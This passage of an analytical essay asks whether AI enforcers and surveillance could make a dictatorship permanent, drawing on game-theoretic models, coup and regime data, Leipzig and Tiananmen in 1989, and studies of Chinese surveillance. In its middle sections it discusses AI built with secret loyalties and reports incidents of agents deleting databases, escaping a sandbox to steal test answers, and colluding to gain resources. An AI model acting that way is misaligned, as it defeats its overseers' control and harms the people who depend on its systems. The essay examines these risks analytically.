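The chance of success, q, depends heavily on what other enforcers do. A soldier who refuses orders will probably go to prison unless the whole garrison refuses too. Once a few units stand aside, q can rise from 10% to 80% in an afternoon, which raises the pay needed for obedience from nothing to 70. No government can raise pay that fast, so a regime may look secure until shortly before it falls.

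Standing aside, as Paine's soldiers do, is less risky than a coup. The reward may be smaller, say 40, but the punishment might be only 10 because officers can blame a late arrival on traffic or confusion. Officers then gain on average from defecting once the chance of success exceeds 20%, instead of 33%.

Some soldiers will not fire on a crowd for any reward a ruler is likely to offer. If obeying a repugnant order feels to an enforcer like a loss of 60, the ruler has to offer 25 even when defection has only a 10% chance of success. *Gradual Disempowerment* points out that a government cannot do too much harm to the part of the population from which it recruits its security forces. Rulers can avoid this limit by using troops from another region or ethnic group, but a world government could not recruit from outside the population it ruled.

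### Watching the enforcers

In *The AI Autocrat* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier consider how AI changes this bargain. A ruler could use AI to watch subordinates more closely, which Gunitsky calls monitoring, or to replace them, which he calls substitution.

Monitoring lowers q. Software can detect that an official has started spending more or meeting different people, so the ruler no longer needs informants who have interests of their own. Suppose a plot takes twenty separate conversations and has a 75% chance of success if it stays secret. If each conversation carries a 2% risk of discovery, the plot stays secret about 67% of the time, and q is about 50%. If surveillance raises that risk to 20%, the plot stays secret about 1% of the time, and q falls below 1%, so the ruler in the table needs to pay nothing.

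The same surveillance is much less effective against a small plot. Two conversations at a 20% risk of discovery would leave q at 48%. Monitoring is therefore more useful against regiments and ministries than against two or three people who already hold the right positions.

AI surveillance also threatens quieter forms of disobedience. *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?* (Nagawa 2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot fully observe what they think or do. An official who disagrees with an order can delay it, leak it or decline to cooperate. States now collect more data on their own staff, and AI can combine records from previously separate systems, so leaders can identify and punish large numbers of officials they consider disloyal. In terms of the inequality, delay becomes riskier once software can show that one office handles a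 certain kind of order more slowly than all the others. The paper covers democracies as well as dictatorships, and a leader could use these tools to remove resistance before becoming a dictator.

Monitoring will also flag loyal people. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, an article co-written by the political scientist Jie Lian, describes a tradeoff in which a low threshold for suspicion catches more challengers but also more innocent people, while a high one misses real threats. Wrongly flagging enforcers makes obedience less attractive to them. If a loyal officer has a 20% chance of losing the job and suffering the full punishment anyway, the pay needed at q = 50% rises from 25 to about 44. Zeilberger describes the same effect, but caused by the ruler's whims instead of software errors.

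A ruler who is feared enough can tolerate mistaken purges. If q is only 1%, anyone who rebels is almost certain to be purged anyway, so even a very high rate of mistaken purges does not make defection worthwhile. Mass terror can therefore work as long as nothing leads people to think a rebellion might succeed. Officials may also resist collectively. Gunitsky mentions a Chinese anti-corruption system that local governments began to roll back under pressure from the people it monitored.

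### Replacing the enforcers

Replacing human enforcers with machines removes the enforcer from the inequality. A machine that only follows orders needs no pay, and a rival cannot win it over with an offer. It also has no career to protect under the next government, whereas Paine's generals stood aside to protect theirs.

Gunitsky's clearest example comes from television. In March 2022 Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at a Russian state channel, walked onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign. Margarita Simonyan, who heads the state network RT, has since said that some of its presenters are AI creations, and was pleased that they "don't need a salary or insurance". AI presenters cannot stage a protest, but Gunitsky and Schneier attribute the absence of later protests on Russian television partly to tighter security and fear, so the use of AI does not fully explain it.

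Governments have announced much larger plans. Russia's digital development minister said in 2025 that AI could replace half the country's officials or slightly more. In 2026 the prime minister of the United Arab Emirates announced that AI agents would take over half of federal government operations within two years. Both are ambitions, and administrative work such as processing permits is very different from arresting people.

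Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, written for the research organisation Forethought, consider what would follow if AI surpassed the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. They identify three dangers:

- **Loyal AI workforces.** Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with systems that obey only them. Strikes and civil disobedience might then have little effect, and the new ruler could go on to replace even the people who had supported the coup.
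- **Secret loyalties.** The people who build an AI system could make it serve them while it appears to serve the public. Military robots might pass every security test and carry out a coup after deployment.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people in a company or government could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to gain power until they were ready to act.

An executive might need no human accomplices to make AI systems secretly loyal. Systems already loyal to the executive could build that loyalty into the next generation, which would pass it on to later ones. A whole AI workforce could inherit it from a few compromised systems. According to a LessWrong post introducing *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to stage a coup first in the United States, or whichever country led in AI, and expand from there.

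Only some of these dangers help a sitting ruler. A workforce loyal to the ruler would keep the ruler in power, but a secret loyalty to someone else would let that person take over. Exclusive access helps whoever has it, who may be a general or the head of an AI company.

Automation leaves fewer people who could betray the ruler, but it also makes each of their posts more valuable to a plotter. Someone who seized control of a fully obedient army would face no soldiers who might refuse orders, so the prize could be far larger than in an ordinary coup. If the prize B rises from 100 to 1,000 while the chance of success q stays at 10% and the penalty for failure F stays at 50, the pay needed for obedience rises from zero to 55.

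*Gradual Disempowerment* describes how replacing people with AI could weaken a state's ties to its population even if nobody planned a coup. Governments have needed citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, which gave governments reasons to provide schooling and political rights. States that live on oil revenue already need taxpayers less, and can use that revenue to buy the loyalty of elites and the army. A state that lived on the output of AI and used AI for policing and war would have very little need for its people.

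The paper also predicts that competition between states will push governments to give AI more power, and Davidson and colleagues worry that military rivalry will lead them to adopt it hastily. A singleton would have no such rivals and could test its AI systems slowly. But if it came to power by winning a race against other states, it would start with the systems it had rushed into service.

### The engineers who remain

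Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that replacing officials with AI would free a ruler from unreliable subordinates. They argue that AI systems need engineers to build, repair and retrain them, and that the ruler cannot judge the engineers' work. The ruler would therefore depend on a small and much less transparent group instead of thousands of officials. They call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Praetorian Guard, which protected Roman emperors and once auctioned off the empire.

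Such people could undermine the ruler without force by changing which threats the system flagged and which reports reached the ruler. In a mutiny like the one Yevgeny Prigozhin led towards Moscow in 2023, they could help the rebel by delaying alerts for a few hours or letting camera feeds fail. This would be Paine's betrayal by inaction, and the ruler could not check their excuses. Controlling this information would also give them the private knowledge of threats that upsets the balance in McMahon and Slantchev's model.

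Selectorate theory suggests that a ruler would also have to pay engineers well. Their coalition is small, which should lower the price of loyalty, but the pool of possible replacements is small too. If a ruler needs fifty engineers and only sixty people understand the system, a defector has about an 83% chance of being useful to the next ruler. The ruler therefore loses nearly all the savings that a 3% chance allowed. This fits Russia's behaviour after the invasion of Ukraine, when technology workers began leaving and the government offered them deferments from conscription and cheaper mortgages, and gave their employers tax breaks. Gunitsky explains that a regime cannot tell in advance which engineers it will need, so it has to keep all of them.

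Most autocracies would depend on foreigners too, because they cannot build the most advanced systems themselves. OpenAI and Oracle, for example, will operate the giant data centre central to the Emirates' AI plans. In June 2026 an American export-control order led Anthropic to shut off its two most advanced models for everyone until the end of the month. Foreign guards have long appealed to rulers because they have little chance of ruling the country themselves. Abu Dhabi paid for a foreign battalion in 2011 to put down revolts. But the guards' home governments may have plans of their own. A singleton would by definition be free of foreign governments, but any country that hoped to become one would first need AI that no other country could switch off.

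All this assumes that people maintain the machines. Gunitsky expects that to remain true for the foreseeable future, but a prominent AI researcher he spoke to was convinced that AI would soon run itself. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that even AGI would make a bureaucracy without people possible. If they are right, a ruler will always have some officials to pay and fear. But they are disputing a forecast, and AI agents already automate software work that takes people hours. A ruler planning for centuries would have good reason to expect machines to take over the maintenance eventually.

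If machines took over the engineers' work, the engineers would lose their bargaining power, because they could no longer threaten to let the system fail. But the ruler would still be unable to check the work. The last human engineers could build a secret loyalty into the machines, which could pass it on after the engineers had gone.

Even so, the objection is much weaker against a regime that needs to trust its engineers only once than against one that always needs them. If there were a constant yearly risk of betrayal by engineers, however small, it would almost certainly happen eventually. If the ruler instead took a single 30% risk while handing maintenance over to machines, and no such risk afterwards, the chance of escaping betrayal by engineers would be 70% however long the regime lasted.

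### From seeing to enforcing

Lian (2026) argues in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that AI gives autocrats extraordinary powers of surveillance, but that they still need people to use coercion, such as imprisoning dissidents identified by surveillance. Those people can shirk, defect or disobey.

Software can already do some of this enforcement. Schneier and Jon Penney, in a July 2026 article on AI surveillance, expect systems that notice minor offences and fine people immediately, rather than weeks later like a speeding ticket sent by mail. A government that controls payments can collect such a fine without sending anyone. But it cannot clear an occupied square with fines, and most people in a revolt no longer care about being fined.

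AI that maintains AI would not by itself answer Lian's objection, because a self-repairing surveillance system still cannot make arrests. The objection fails only if machines can also do the physical work of enforcement, including guarding prisoners, searching buildings and firing weapons, and can build and repair the robots that do it. Until then, the ruler has to keep q low among the human police. Surveillance helps with that, so it contributes to enforcement even while people carry it out.

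A ruler with machines that can kill but cannot arrest people might still frighten a population into obedience. This threat would be cruder than policing, and each use of it would risk turning people who only wanted to be left alone into rebels.

### What obedient machines would have to guarantee

*Gradual Disempowerment* states in passing that AI systems, "if successfully controlled", do not build power bases of their own or challenge authority out of conviction. The case for replacing human enforcers with AI depends on that condition, which the inequality does not test. A ruler controls people partly by adjusting w and F, but threats do not work on AI in that way, so control has to come from how the AI is built and supervised.

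*Algorithmic A-Legality* argues that authoritarian states are as vulnerable to autonomous AI as any others, and compares such AI to a market crash or to pollution blowing across a border. Those comparisons work best for AI that comes from outside the state, but a world government that had banned all rival systems would have only its own to worry about.

Autonomous weapons would worry a ruler if they behaved like some AI systems in 2026. *AIs as Modern Genies* (2026), by Barath Raghavan and Schneier, describes an agent that ran into a problem during a routine task and deleted a company's database and all its backups. It also describes an unreleased OpenAI model that escaped an isolated test environment and hacked another company to steal the answers to its test. Both systems were doing the jobs they had been given, but in ways their controllers did not intend. OpenAI had turned off the model's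 safety filters for the test but had intended to keep it isolated.

Machine enforcers might also conspire against a ruler. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that groups of AI agents at OpenAI worked together over the summer to cheat on tasks and acquire resources and internet access, and that some of them chose leaders. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien campaign against the development of superhuman AI and interpret these events in the most alarming way. None of the agents was trying to overthrow a government, but they coordinated to some extent without orders, and coordination is the hardest part of a human mutiny.

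Replacing human guards with copies of one AI model makes the problem of disloyalty worse because all the copies could be disloyal at once. Suppose each of a thousand human guards independently has a 1% chance of being disloyal. The ruler should expect about ten traitors and will almost never have more than thirty. If a thousand machine guards are copies of one model that has a 1% chance of a hidden disloyalty, there is a 99% chance of no traitors and a 1% chance of a thousand. A ruler could spread this risk by using several independently built models, but would have to prevent them from colluding and find a way to settle disputes between them.

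People who maintain the machines may notice a problem and correct it, so this objection gets stronger when AI maintains AI, while the objections about engineers and police get weaker. Rulers would then have to rely on alignment to secure obedience, instead of the pay, fear and human inspection they rely on now.

The regime would have to secure the loyalty of every new generation of AI. If each generation had a 99% chance of inheriting the right loyalty, the chance that all of the first hundred would do so is about 37%. Keeping an old, trusted version to test its successors would help, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest, provided the old version could understand systems much more capable than itself. The machines would also have to report honestly to the ruler, including about their own failures, because the ruler would depend on them for information.

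An AI that reliably followed the law would refuse some of a dictator's orders, as a conscientious officer might. The dictator needs an AI that puts one person's orders above the law, even orders to attack people who pose no danger. Research on making AI do what its developers intend could help to build either kind of AI. Davidson and colleagues want auditors to look for secret loyalties to protect against coups, but a dictator would want the same audits to check that the army was not secretly loyal to someone else.

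The machines must also be able to identify the ruler, and they need instructions for what to do when that person is ill, under duress or dead. If they obey a named successor, they will carry out the successor's reforms too. Preventing those reforms would require giving the machines authority to overrule the successor. They would then pose the same danger as human guards, who have the power to remove a ruler.

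## What past regimes show about surveillance, force and collapse

If rulers depend on their enforcers as much as the models imply, most dictators who fall should be removed by people close to them. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted 316 authoritarian leaders who lost power between 1946 and 2008 other than by natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election or hereditary succession. He could establish how 303 of them fell.

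| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik uses "coup" for any forced removal by an insider, whether or not soldiers took part, so he counts Leonid Brezhnev's ousting of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. A world ruler would not face foreign intervention (the last row of the table), but it removed only 16 of these leaders. The count begins in 1946, however, so it leaves out the defeats of Nazi Germany, Mussolini's Italy and imperial Japan.

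The small number of uprisings probably understates the danger that popular protest poses to rulers, because a crowd can persuade insiders to act. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu ordered his security forces to disperse protesters in Bucharest. Protests then spread across the country, the army refused to go on using force, and within three days Ceaușescu was under arrest. Svolik counts this as an uprising, though the army's refusal did much to bring Ceaușescu down. *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (Chenoweth and Cebul, 2026) describes how youth protests against Madagascar's president ended in a military coup in 2025. Surveillance that kept crowds off the streets might therefore prevent some coups too.

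Only a few dictators become so powerful that their allies can no longer credibly threaten them. Svolik calls these leaders established autocrats. They get there through a series of small power grabs, which their allies tolerate because they are unsure that a rebellion would succeed. Established autocrats tend to rule for a long time and to lose power in ways other than being overthrown by their allies. Stalin died of a stroke, a foreign invasion removed Saddam Hussein, and an uprising removed Muammar Gaddafi. A singleton's ruler would presumably be an established autocrat, so the 68% is a better guide to the dangers a ruler would face while gaining that much power than to those that would remain afterwards.

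### How long regimes last

A dictatorship can outlive its dictator. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, define a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued when Hosni Mubarak succeeded the assassinated Anwar Sadat, because the same group stayed in charge. In Iran, one autocratic regime ended and another began when clerics replaced the Shah in 1979.

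By one count, 280 autocratic regimes held power between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. The median regime lasted 14 years. The median was 8 years for military regimes and also for personalist ones, in which one person controls policy and appointments. Military regimes had about a 13% chance of falling in any given year, and monarchies about 2%. The figure for monarchies comes from only 19 cases, seven of which were still in power in 2010.

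A median lifespan of 14 years corresponds to a steady risk of ending of about 5% a year. At that rate, about one regime in 140 would last a century. At the monarchies' 2%, about 13% would last a century and about one in 600 million would last a thousand years. The most durable kind of autocracy in the modern record is therefore far from permanent, unless its risk falls as it ages.

People can also live under dictatorship for much longer than any one regime lasts. More than half of the regimes that fell gave way to another autocracy, and the median unbroken stretch of autocratic rule is 23 or 28 years, depending on which of two other datasets one uses. A world state could likewise pass from one set of oppressors to the next, so its subjects could remain oppressed even if none of its rulers made themselves permanent.

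This definition also means that a regime is likely to outlast the total control it imposes. China counts as the same regime under Mao and under the leaders who dismantled much of what he had built, because the Communist Party kept choosing the leaders.

### When soldiers refuse

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (Stephan and Chenoweth, 2008) examines 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006 to find out how much enforcers matter when a population turns against its government. Most of the campaigns aimed to overthrow a regime, expel an occupier or secede. The study counts a campaign as a success if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a visible effect on the outcome. By this standard, 53% of nonviolent campaigns and 26% of violent ones succeeded.

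Security forces defected in about 52% of the successful nonviolent campaigns studied and 32% of the successful violent ones. Defection here means a large-scale, systematic breakdown in carrying out orders, so individual desertions did not count.

Their most striking result is that defections multiplied a nonviolent campaign's odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures, by 46. This is easy to misread as a 46-fold increase in the chance of success. If a campaign without defections were half as likely to succeed as to fail, defections would make it 23 times as likely to succeed as to fail. Leaving partial successes aside, its chance of success would rise from 33% to 96%, or about threefold.

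Even a threefold rise would be large, but defections may not have caused all of it. Stephan and Chenoweth recorded each campaign once, at its peak, so they could not tell whether defections led to victory or soldiers changed sides because they could see who was winning. They also warn that their list may miss movements that governments crushed at the start, which would include the cases where surveillance worked as its advocates hope.

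Nearly half of the successful nonviolent campaigns won without any large-scale defection. Stephan and Chenoweth suggest that officials and other civilians sometimes withdrew their support instead, as in many of the European revolutions of 1989. A ruler with perfectly obedient soldiers could still have lost power this way, unless machines had replaced the officials too.

Governments have defeated a larger share of the campaigns against them in recent years. *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth, 2020), using data updated to cover 1900 to 2019, found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns peaked at 65% in the 1990s and fell below 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. For mass movements demanding democracy, a narrower group, the *Nonviolent Action Lab* page of Harvard's Ash Center puts the defeat rate since 2010 at about 90%.

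One possible reason that nonviolent campaigns had come to fail more often was that governments had become better at keeping their security forces from defecting, according to Waging Nonviolence (2017), a news site on protest movements. Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements, which had shrunk and come to rely too much on street demonstrations. At its peak, the average campaign drew 2.7% of the population in the 1990s and 1.3% after 2010. But the two explanations are hard to separate, since people may stay at home because they expect the state to identify them.

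Even harsh repression sometimes fails. The government of Bangladesh killed hundreds of protesters in July 2024, and public anger forced the prime minister, Sheikh Hasina, to flee the country in August. In Tanzania, by contrast, a crackdown after the 2025 election killed more than a thousand people, and the government stayed in power.

### Leipzig, October 1989

East Germany had one of the densest surveillance systems of any state. *The Unofficial Collaborators (IM) of the MfS*, published by Germany's federal archive, the Bundesarchiv, reports that the secret police, the Stasi, had about 189,000 informants in 1989, about one for every 90 citizens. The Stasi also had about 91,000 full-time staff, so roughly one East German in sixty worked for it in some capacity. Informants joined opposition groups and reported on colleagues, friends and schoolmates. The size of the network took years to establish,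 and DW's *Citizen Spies* (2008) gives an earlier estimate of 174,000 informants.

The state was also willing to use force. On 7 October 1989, its fortieth anniversary, police in Leipzig used batons, dogs and a water cannon to break up a crowd that at times exceeded 4,000 people, according to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 7, 1989*. The next large demonstration was due two days later, after the Monday prayers for peace in the city's churches.

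In *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999), the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle reconstructs how the East German authorities prepared to stop the protests of October 1989. On 8 October the country's leader, Erich Honecker, telegraphed the regional party secretaries that they must prevent any further riots from the outset. The head of the Stasi put all staff on full alert and ordered them to carry their weapons at all times. In Leipzig, commanders assembled about 8,000 police, Stasi troops, soldiers and factory militiamen, along with some 5,000 party members and state employees who were to argue with the protesters. If a march formed anyway, the forces were to split it up, surround each group and arrest the ringleaders.

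More than 70,000 people marched in Leipzig in 1989. The BBC's *East Germany 1989* reports that many of them feared the police would open fire, because the killings in Beijing that June were still fresh in their minds. The Interior Ministry's chief of staff, watching by live video link in Berlin, concluded that there was no way to push such a crowd off the ring road. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister to agree that the forces should only protect themselves. Helmut Hackenberg, the acting head of the party in Leipzig, then ordered the forces to take no action unless the marchers attacked. Hackenberg had telephoned Egon Krenz, a senior party leader in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the railway station, but the marchers had passed the station by the time Krenz called back.

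Accounts differ on who decided to back down. According to the Museum in der Runden Ecke's *October 9, 1989*, Hackenberg revoked the order independently because nobody could reach Honecker by phone. According to Hertle, the police chief first cleared the decision with the minister. In both versions, officials in Leipzig began the retreat and Honecker did not approve it. Honecker resigned nine days later, and the Berlin Wall opened on 9 November.

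Police commanders had been expecting up to 50,000 demonstrators since 6 October, so lack of warning was not the main problem. They still had too few people to carry out their plan. The Stasi's methods suited small groups that an informant could join, and were much less useful against tens of thousands of people who belonged to no group and had decided to walk into the city centre on the same evening.

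Some of the enforcers had also dropped out beforehand. Only one militia battalion turned up at full strength, and Hertle found that in five other militia units half the members had stayed at home or changed sides. Machines would have turned up, and the ratio of nearly nine marchers to each member of the security forces would have mattered much less. But the interior minister and Hackenberg would still have had to decide whether to use them on a peaceful crowd. To remove that uncertainty, a ruler would have to take the decision away from local officials as well as from the police.

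### Beijing, June 1989

Four months before the Leipzig march, China's leaders did use the army against protesters. Major General Xu Qinxian, commander of the 38th Group Army, refused an order to lead troops into Beijing to help clear Tiananmen Square. A military court tried him in secret, and the story remained unclear until a video of the trial leaked in 2025. Human Rights in China published a transcript, *The Case of Xu Qinxian Resisting the Martial Law Order* (2025). According to Small Wars Journal's *Leaked Top Secret PLA Court-Martial* (2025), the trial took place on 17 March 1990 and the charge was disobeying a martial-law order.

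*The Secret Trial of the General Who Refused to Attack Tiananmen Square*, in The New York Times, reports that Xu told the judges he had refused out of both conscience and professional judgement, since sending armed troops against civilians would lead to chaos and bloodshed. Other commanders obeyed, and the 38th Group Army itself entered Beijing under a different officer. On 3 and 4 June soldiers killed hundreds of unarmed people, and by some estimates thousands.

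Stephan and Chenoweth would not count Xu's refusal as a defection, because the chain of command held. One general's refusal changes little if the government can replace him within days and the rest of the army keeps obeying orders. In Leipzig, by contrast, militiamen stayed away in large numbers and the officials in charge all backed down within the same hour.

Automated forces could also have made far more difference in Leipzig, where human reluctance may have changed the outcome, than in Beijing. An automated army would have spared the Chinese government an embarrassing trial, but the government prevailed with human soldiers. Rulers whose troops already obey gain least from replacing them, though they cannot be sure in advance that the troops will obey.

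### North Korea and the problem of succession

North Korea is the strongest modern example of lasting total control. The Kim family has ruled since 1948, and power has passed from father to son twice, in 1994 and 2011. The regime survived the loss of its Soviet patron and a famine in the 1990s. Neither heir reformed the system as Khrushchev, Deng Xiaoping and Gorbachev did after taking power. Kim Jong Un had his uncle by marriage, Jang Song Thaek, executed in 2013, so the third ruler still saw danger within the inner circle.

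The regime achieved this with informers, prison camps and closed borders, mostly without advanced technology. Hereditary succession may have helped more than surveillance did, since monarchies were the most durable type of regime in Geddes and colleagues' data. At the monarchies' failure rate of 2% a year, a regime has about a one in five chance of lasting 78 years, so North Korea's age need not have a special explanation. Caplan expected such isolation to work for only a few generations, and North Korea's three generations are too few to test that.

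Caplan worries that life extension could solve the succession problem. Sandberg estimates that the average dictator would gain only about four years from never ageing, but this average is a poor guide to whether Caplan is right. In one of the datasets that Geddes and colleagues use, dictators last about seven years on average before somebody ousts them, so most of them lose power long before old age could end their rule.

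Suppose dictators take power 30 years before they would die naturally. A dictator who faces a 14% risk of removal each year would gain about five weeks of rule, on average, from never ageing, while one who faces a 1% risk would gain about 74 years. If one dictator in twenty faced the lower risk and the rest faced the higher one, the average gain would be a little under four years, close to Sandberg's figure, and nearly all of it would go to the secure few. These numbers are only illustrative, but they show how Sandberg and Caplan could both be right, because life extension would do little for an ordinary dictator but a great deal for one whom nobody could remove.

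Geddes and colleagues found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies also brought down the regime. If every succession carried that risk, a regime would survive ten successions about once in 400 attempts. Planned handovers are probably much safer than the average leadership change, which includes coups and revolutions. Still, to last a thousand years, a regime that had to change leaders every few decades would need to make each handover extremely safe.

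Rulers have a reason to avoid having an obvious heir, because an heir with their own power base is also an obvious person to lead a coup. A commenter on a post by the researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that dictators deliberately keep anyone else from becoming the strongest figure, which protects them while they live but leaves the state unstable when they die. North Korea avoided this problem by keeping the choice within one family, but hereditary rule depends on each generation producing a capable heir who wants to continue it.

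### Whether durable dictatorship is a literary idea

Armstrong's post, *Orwell and fictional evidence for dictatorship stability*, argues that people believe a dictatorship could last forever partly because they have read about it in novels. Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* encourages readers to treat dictatorship as an absorbing state, which a society can leave only by revolution and can't leave at all if surveillance makes revolution impossible.

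Armstrong thinks there is little historical support for this. Robespierre's own colleagues deposed him, and the Terror in revolutionary France lasted less than a year. The worst of Stalinism ended when Stalin died. Gorbachev opened up the Soviet system from the top, and British governments widened the right to vote when they were not close to being overthrown. All these changes came from inside the government, so surveillance of the public would not have stopped them.

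Armstrong accepts that the future may differ from the past, since new surveillance technology could make an Orwellian state possible and a world government would face no pressure to match better-run neighbours. Rulers may also have made concessions because they feared revolutions that never came. If that fear explains much of the reform in Armstrong's examples, surveillance that removed the fear could prevent such reform as well as revolt.

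One reply was that Armstrong had chosen the wrong starting points. Stalin and Mao were among the most brutal rulers of the century, so their successors were likely to be milder under any system. One could equally ask why Stalin and Mao were so much worse than their predecessors. Stalin's rule also became harsher ten to twenty years after the revolution, and Mao launched the Cultural Revolution late in life.

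This reply weakens the claim that dictatorships tend to improve, but it also counts against permanent totalitarianism. If extreme rulers are rare and each successor's character is partly a matter of chance, a regime will not stay extreme for long unless it can make every successor resemble the founder. Caplan fears that personality screening could do this, and *AGI and Lock-in* proposes doing it with a stored artificial mind.

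Another commenter objected that Orwell had described a particular system and explained how it might last, so the short lives of ordinary dictatorships do not refute him. Many dictators never come close to total control. Oceania, the state in the novel, may not even have a living dictator, since the party rules collectively behind the image of Big Brother. Armstrong answered that Orwell had only imagined how such a state might be stable, which is no evidence that a real one could be. The same objection could be made to a singleton. A detailed mechanism justifies departing from the historical average only to the extent that there is evidence the mechanism works.

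### Neighbours and human guards

No regime in these datasets ruled the world, and outsiders affected most of them in ways that a count of invasions leaves out. For example, in the two months before the Leipzig march, thousands of East Germans escaped to the West through Hungary and Austria. A world state would have no open border for people to escape through, but it would also have no foreign patrons like those that have propped up many dictators.

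Ancient Egypt is a doubtful precedent for a permanent regime, because its culture lasted far longer than any group's hold on power. Dozens of dynasties ruled Egypt, and by Geddes and colleagues' definition most changes of dynasty would count as the end of one regime and the start of another. A reader of Caplan's 2005 post on Econlib had suggested Egypt as a state that lasted for thousands of years because nothing outside pushed it to change.

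Every one of these regimes also needed large numbers of people to carry out its orders, so nobody has observed how one behaves without them. For a crude estimate of what could change, suppose that regimes fall for the same reasons as Svolik's leaders, and that a singleton with automated enforcers eliminated every coup and foreign intervention. The remaining causes account for about 27% of falls, so the typical yearly risk would drop from about 5% to 1.3%. The regime would then have roughly a one in four chance of lasting a century, but well below a one in 100,000 chance of lasting a thousand years. To do better, it would also have to prevent nearly all uprisings, assassinations and public pressure for reform, without its machines creating new risks of collapse.

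## Statistical studies of whether digital surveillance reduces unrest

Dense surveillance failed to save the East German government, but a single case cannot show whether surveillance usually helps a ruler. Economists and political scientists have therefore compared many places, especially in China, where local police forces acquired cameras and software at different times.

The main difficulty for these studies is that governments buy surveillance where they expect trouble. Suppose a city with 100 protests a year installs cameras and has 80 the next year, while a quiet city with 10 protests a year buys none. The cameras may have prevented 20 protests, but comparing the two cities would show eight times as many protests in the one with cameras. Comparing the same city before and after it installs cameras can mislead in the opposite direction. If the city bought them after an unusually bad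 year, protests would probably have fallen anyway.

### Facial recognition and the weather

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues used the weather to avoid part of this problem. They took 9,267 incidents of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 from GDELT, a database of events extracted from news reports. To measure how much facial recognition the police had, they searched about three million government contracts and found 28,023 that public security agencies had signed with facial-recognition companies. One contract, in Heilongjiang province, called for a system to cover at least 30 million people.

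Police bought more in response to unrest. When unrest in a prefecture, a unit between a county and a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much a figure typically varies), police purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had barely risen before the unrest did.

Beraja and colleagues therefore asked how strongly unrest in each prefecture responded to weather that tends to bring it about. Weather can make it harder for people to gather or for police to move, and extreme conditions can cause grievances. On days with unrest elsewhere in China, local weather helped predict whether a prefecture would have unrest too. Police cannot choose the weather, so days when it favors unrest work somewhat like random tests of the local police.

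In a prefecture with an average amount of police facial recognition, weather one standard deviation more favourable to unrest raised unrest by about 0.92 standard deviations. Where the police had one standard deviation more of the technology, the same weather raised unrest by about 0.69, a quarter less. A similar increase in the combined stock of facial recognition and high-resolution cameras cut the effect from 0.91 to 0.34, but cameras alone did not reduce it. The estimates are imprecise, and the true reduction from facial recognition alone could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about half.

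Police purchases of facial recognition were not random, unlike the weather, so forces that bought more may also have become harsher or better organised in other ways at the same time. Some checks make this less likely. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies had no clear effect on unrest, so a general enthusiasm for technology does not explain the result. Allowing for police hiring also hardly changed the result.

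Recorded unrest is also an imperfect measure of protest. Only about a quarter of the incidents were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as threats of a boycott. Chinese authorities could have kept some incidents out of the news, although Beraja and colleagues found similar numbers in reports from Radio Free Asia, an American-funded broadcaster.

In average weather, prefectures with more police AI had almost exactly as much unrest as the others. This doesn't show that the AI had no effect, because police bought it where they expected trouble. The study by Beraja and colleagues is good evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest, but weak evidence of how much it reduces total unrest. They do not credit AI with most of China's political stability.

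They also found that repression helped pay for better technology. Two years after winning a first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for ordinary businesses. Such companies also became about three times as likely to start exporting. Political control and innovation supported each other in this industry, whereas Caplan expects closed totalitarian states to fall behind their rivals.

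### More arrests and less welfare

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt*, studied what local governments do with the information they collect. A dictator who cannot tell radicals from mildly unhappy citizens has to spend money on everyone, through welfare and public services, to keep the mildly unhappy from joining the radicals. Xu argues that a dictator who can identify the radicals will arrest them and spend less on everybody else.

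China built the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system, in stages. This let Xu compare changes over time in counties that had the system with changes over the same period in counties that did not yet have it. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effect of differences between counties that stay constant over time. It gives the right answer only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the system.

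About 40 prefectures had finished the first stage of the Golden Shield, mostly databases and identity checks, by 2005, and about 280 finished it later. Security spending in the early group's counties then rose 11.6% more than in the others. A second method, which allows for each county's previous spending, gave a difference of 3.6%, and Xu treats the two figures as upper and lower bounds. Both exclude the project's own cost, most of which the central government paid.

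The second stage brought street cameras to 660 pilot counties and districts in three waves between 2008 and 2012. The yearly number of recorded political prisoners per county rose by about 0.1 more in the pilot areas than elsewhere. That nearly doubled the average of 0.13, but it amounts to about one extra prisoner per county per decade. The result held when Xu left out Beijing, Tibet and Xinjiang, where the authorities arrest far more activists.

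After the first stage, annual security spending per county rose by about 29 million yuan more in the early group, while welfare spending grew by about 31 million yuan less and agricultural spending by about 10 million yuan less. The shortfall in these and other services was about 60% larger than the extra security spending, so the counties had not simply moved money from services to security.

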